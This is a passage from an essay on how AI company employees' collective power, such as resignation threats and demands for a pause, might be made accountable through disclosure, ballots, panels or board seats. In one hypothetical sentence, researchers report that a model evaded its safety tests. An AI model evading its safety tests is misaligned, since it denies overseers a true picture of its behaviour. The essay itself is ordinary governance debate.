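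The principle about serious harm seems the most defensible of the four. It lets staff resist a project that could kill people, but doesn't let them use their value to the company to pick its directors. Its weakness is that people can disagree about what counts as "serious". Sutskever said he signed the 2023 letter to save OpenAI from destruction, and a defence official could say that sending soldiers into battle with worse tools is a serious harm too. If the signers alone decide, the principle barely limits them.

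### Could the power be made more accountable?

Signers could publish their reasons. If 200 researchers say that a model evaded its safety tests, outside experts can examine the claim, and the public can judge whether the demand fits the danger. But the best evidence may be in documents that staff have promised to keep secret, so the company could fire them for disclosing it. Publicity also makes a threat more coercive, which is why Dubik wants officers to resign quietly.

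Signers could also disclose what they stand to gain or lose, including shares and job offers from competitors. If signers of the 2023 letter had done this, readers would have learned how many of them hoped to sell shares. Disclosure can also help honest signers, since a researcher who would lose $2 million if her campaign succeeded is easier to believe. But it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and when 700 people all own shares, it doesn't reveal which of them signed for the money.

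Employees who demand a pause claim less authority than those who demand a different decision, because management still decides what happens next. OpenAI's staff, for example, could have asked the board to suspend its decision until an outside investigator had reported, without asking any director to resign. However, a six-month pause can decide which company wins a race, and staff could keep renewing a pause until it became a ban. Some pauses are also dangerous in themselves. If staff stopped all work on a released model, nobody would fix a newly discovered security flaw.

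A secret ballot would protect people who disagree with their colleagues. It would have let OpenAI's reluctant signers in 2023 say no without Altman finding out. But management would have less reason to fear the result, as with anonymous signatures. Someone must also decide who gets a vote. Suppose 70% of a company's 1,000 researchers want a pause, but only 40% of its 3,000 other employees do. The pause would win a researchers-only ballot by 700 to 300, but lose a company-wide one by 2,100 to 1,900.

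To avoid judging their own case, staff could agree to resign only if an independent panel found that the company had created a serious danger. But the panel would be unelected too, and much of the power would pass to whoever appointed it. Staff and the company would each distrust a panel chosen by the other. A panel appointed by the government would have a better claim to speak for the public, but a government willing to create one could simply give it the power to stop the model.

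Elected staff seats on the board would give employees a regular voice, so they would have less need for threats. Anderson told the University of Michigan that codetermination, Germany's system of joint management by worker and investor representatives, deserves serious consideration. In the largest German companies, employees fill half the seats on the supervisory board, but the chair, normally from the shareholders' side, can break a tie, so employees can influence decisions but not veto them. In her lectures, Anderson cites a finding that 85% of US workers would like management and workers to run firms jointly. She also says that such an arrangement is illegal in the United States because labour law prohibits company unions.

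An employee-elected director on OpenAI's board in 2023 would have heard the case against Altman before the vote, and might have persuaded the other directors to explain it to employees. She might also have warned Altman. She would have owed her seat to employees, many of whom were waiting to sell their shares. Employees at an AI company could as easily elect someone who promised to protect the share price as someone who promised to slow development, and nobody outside the company would have a vote.
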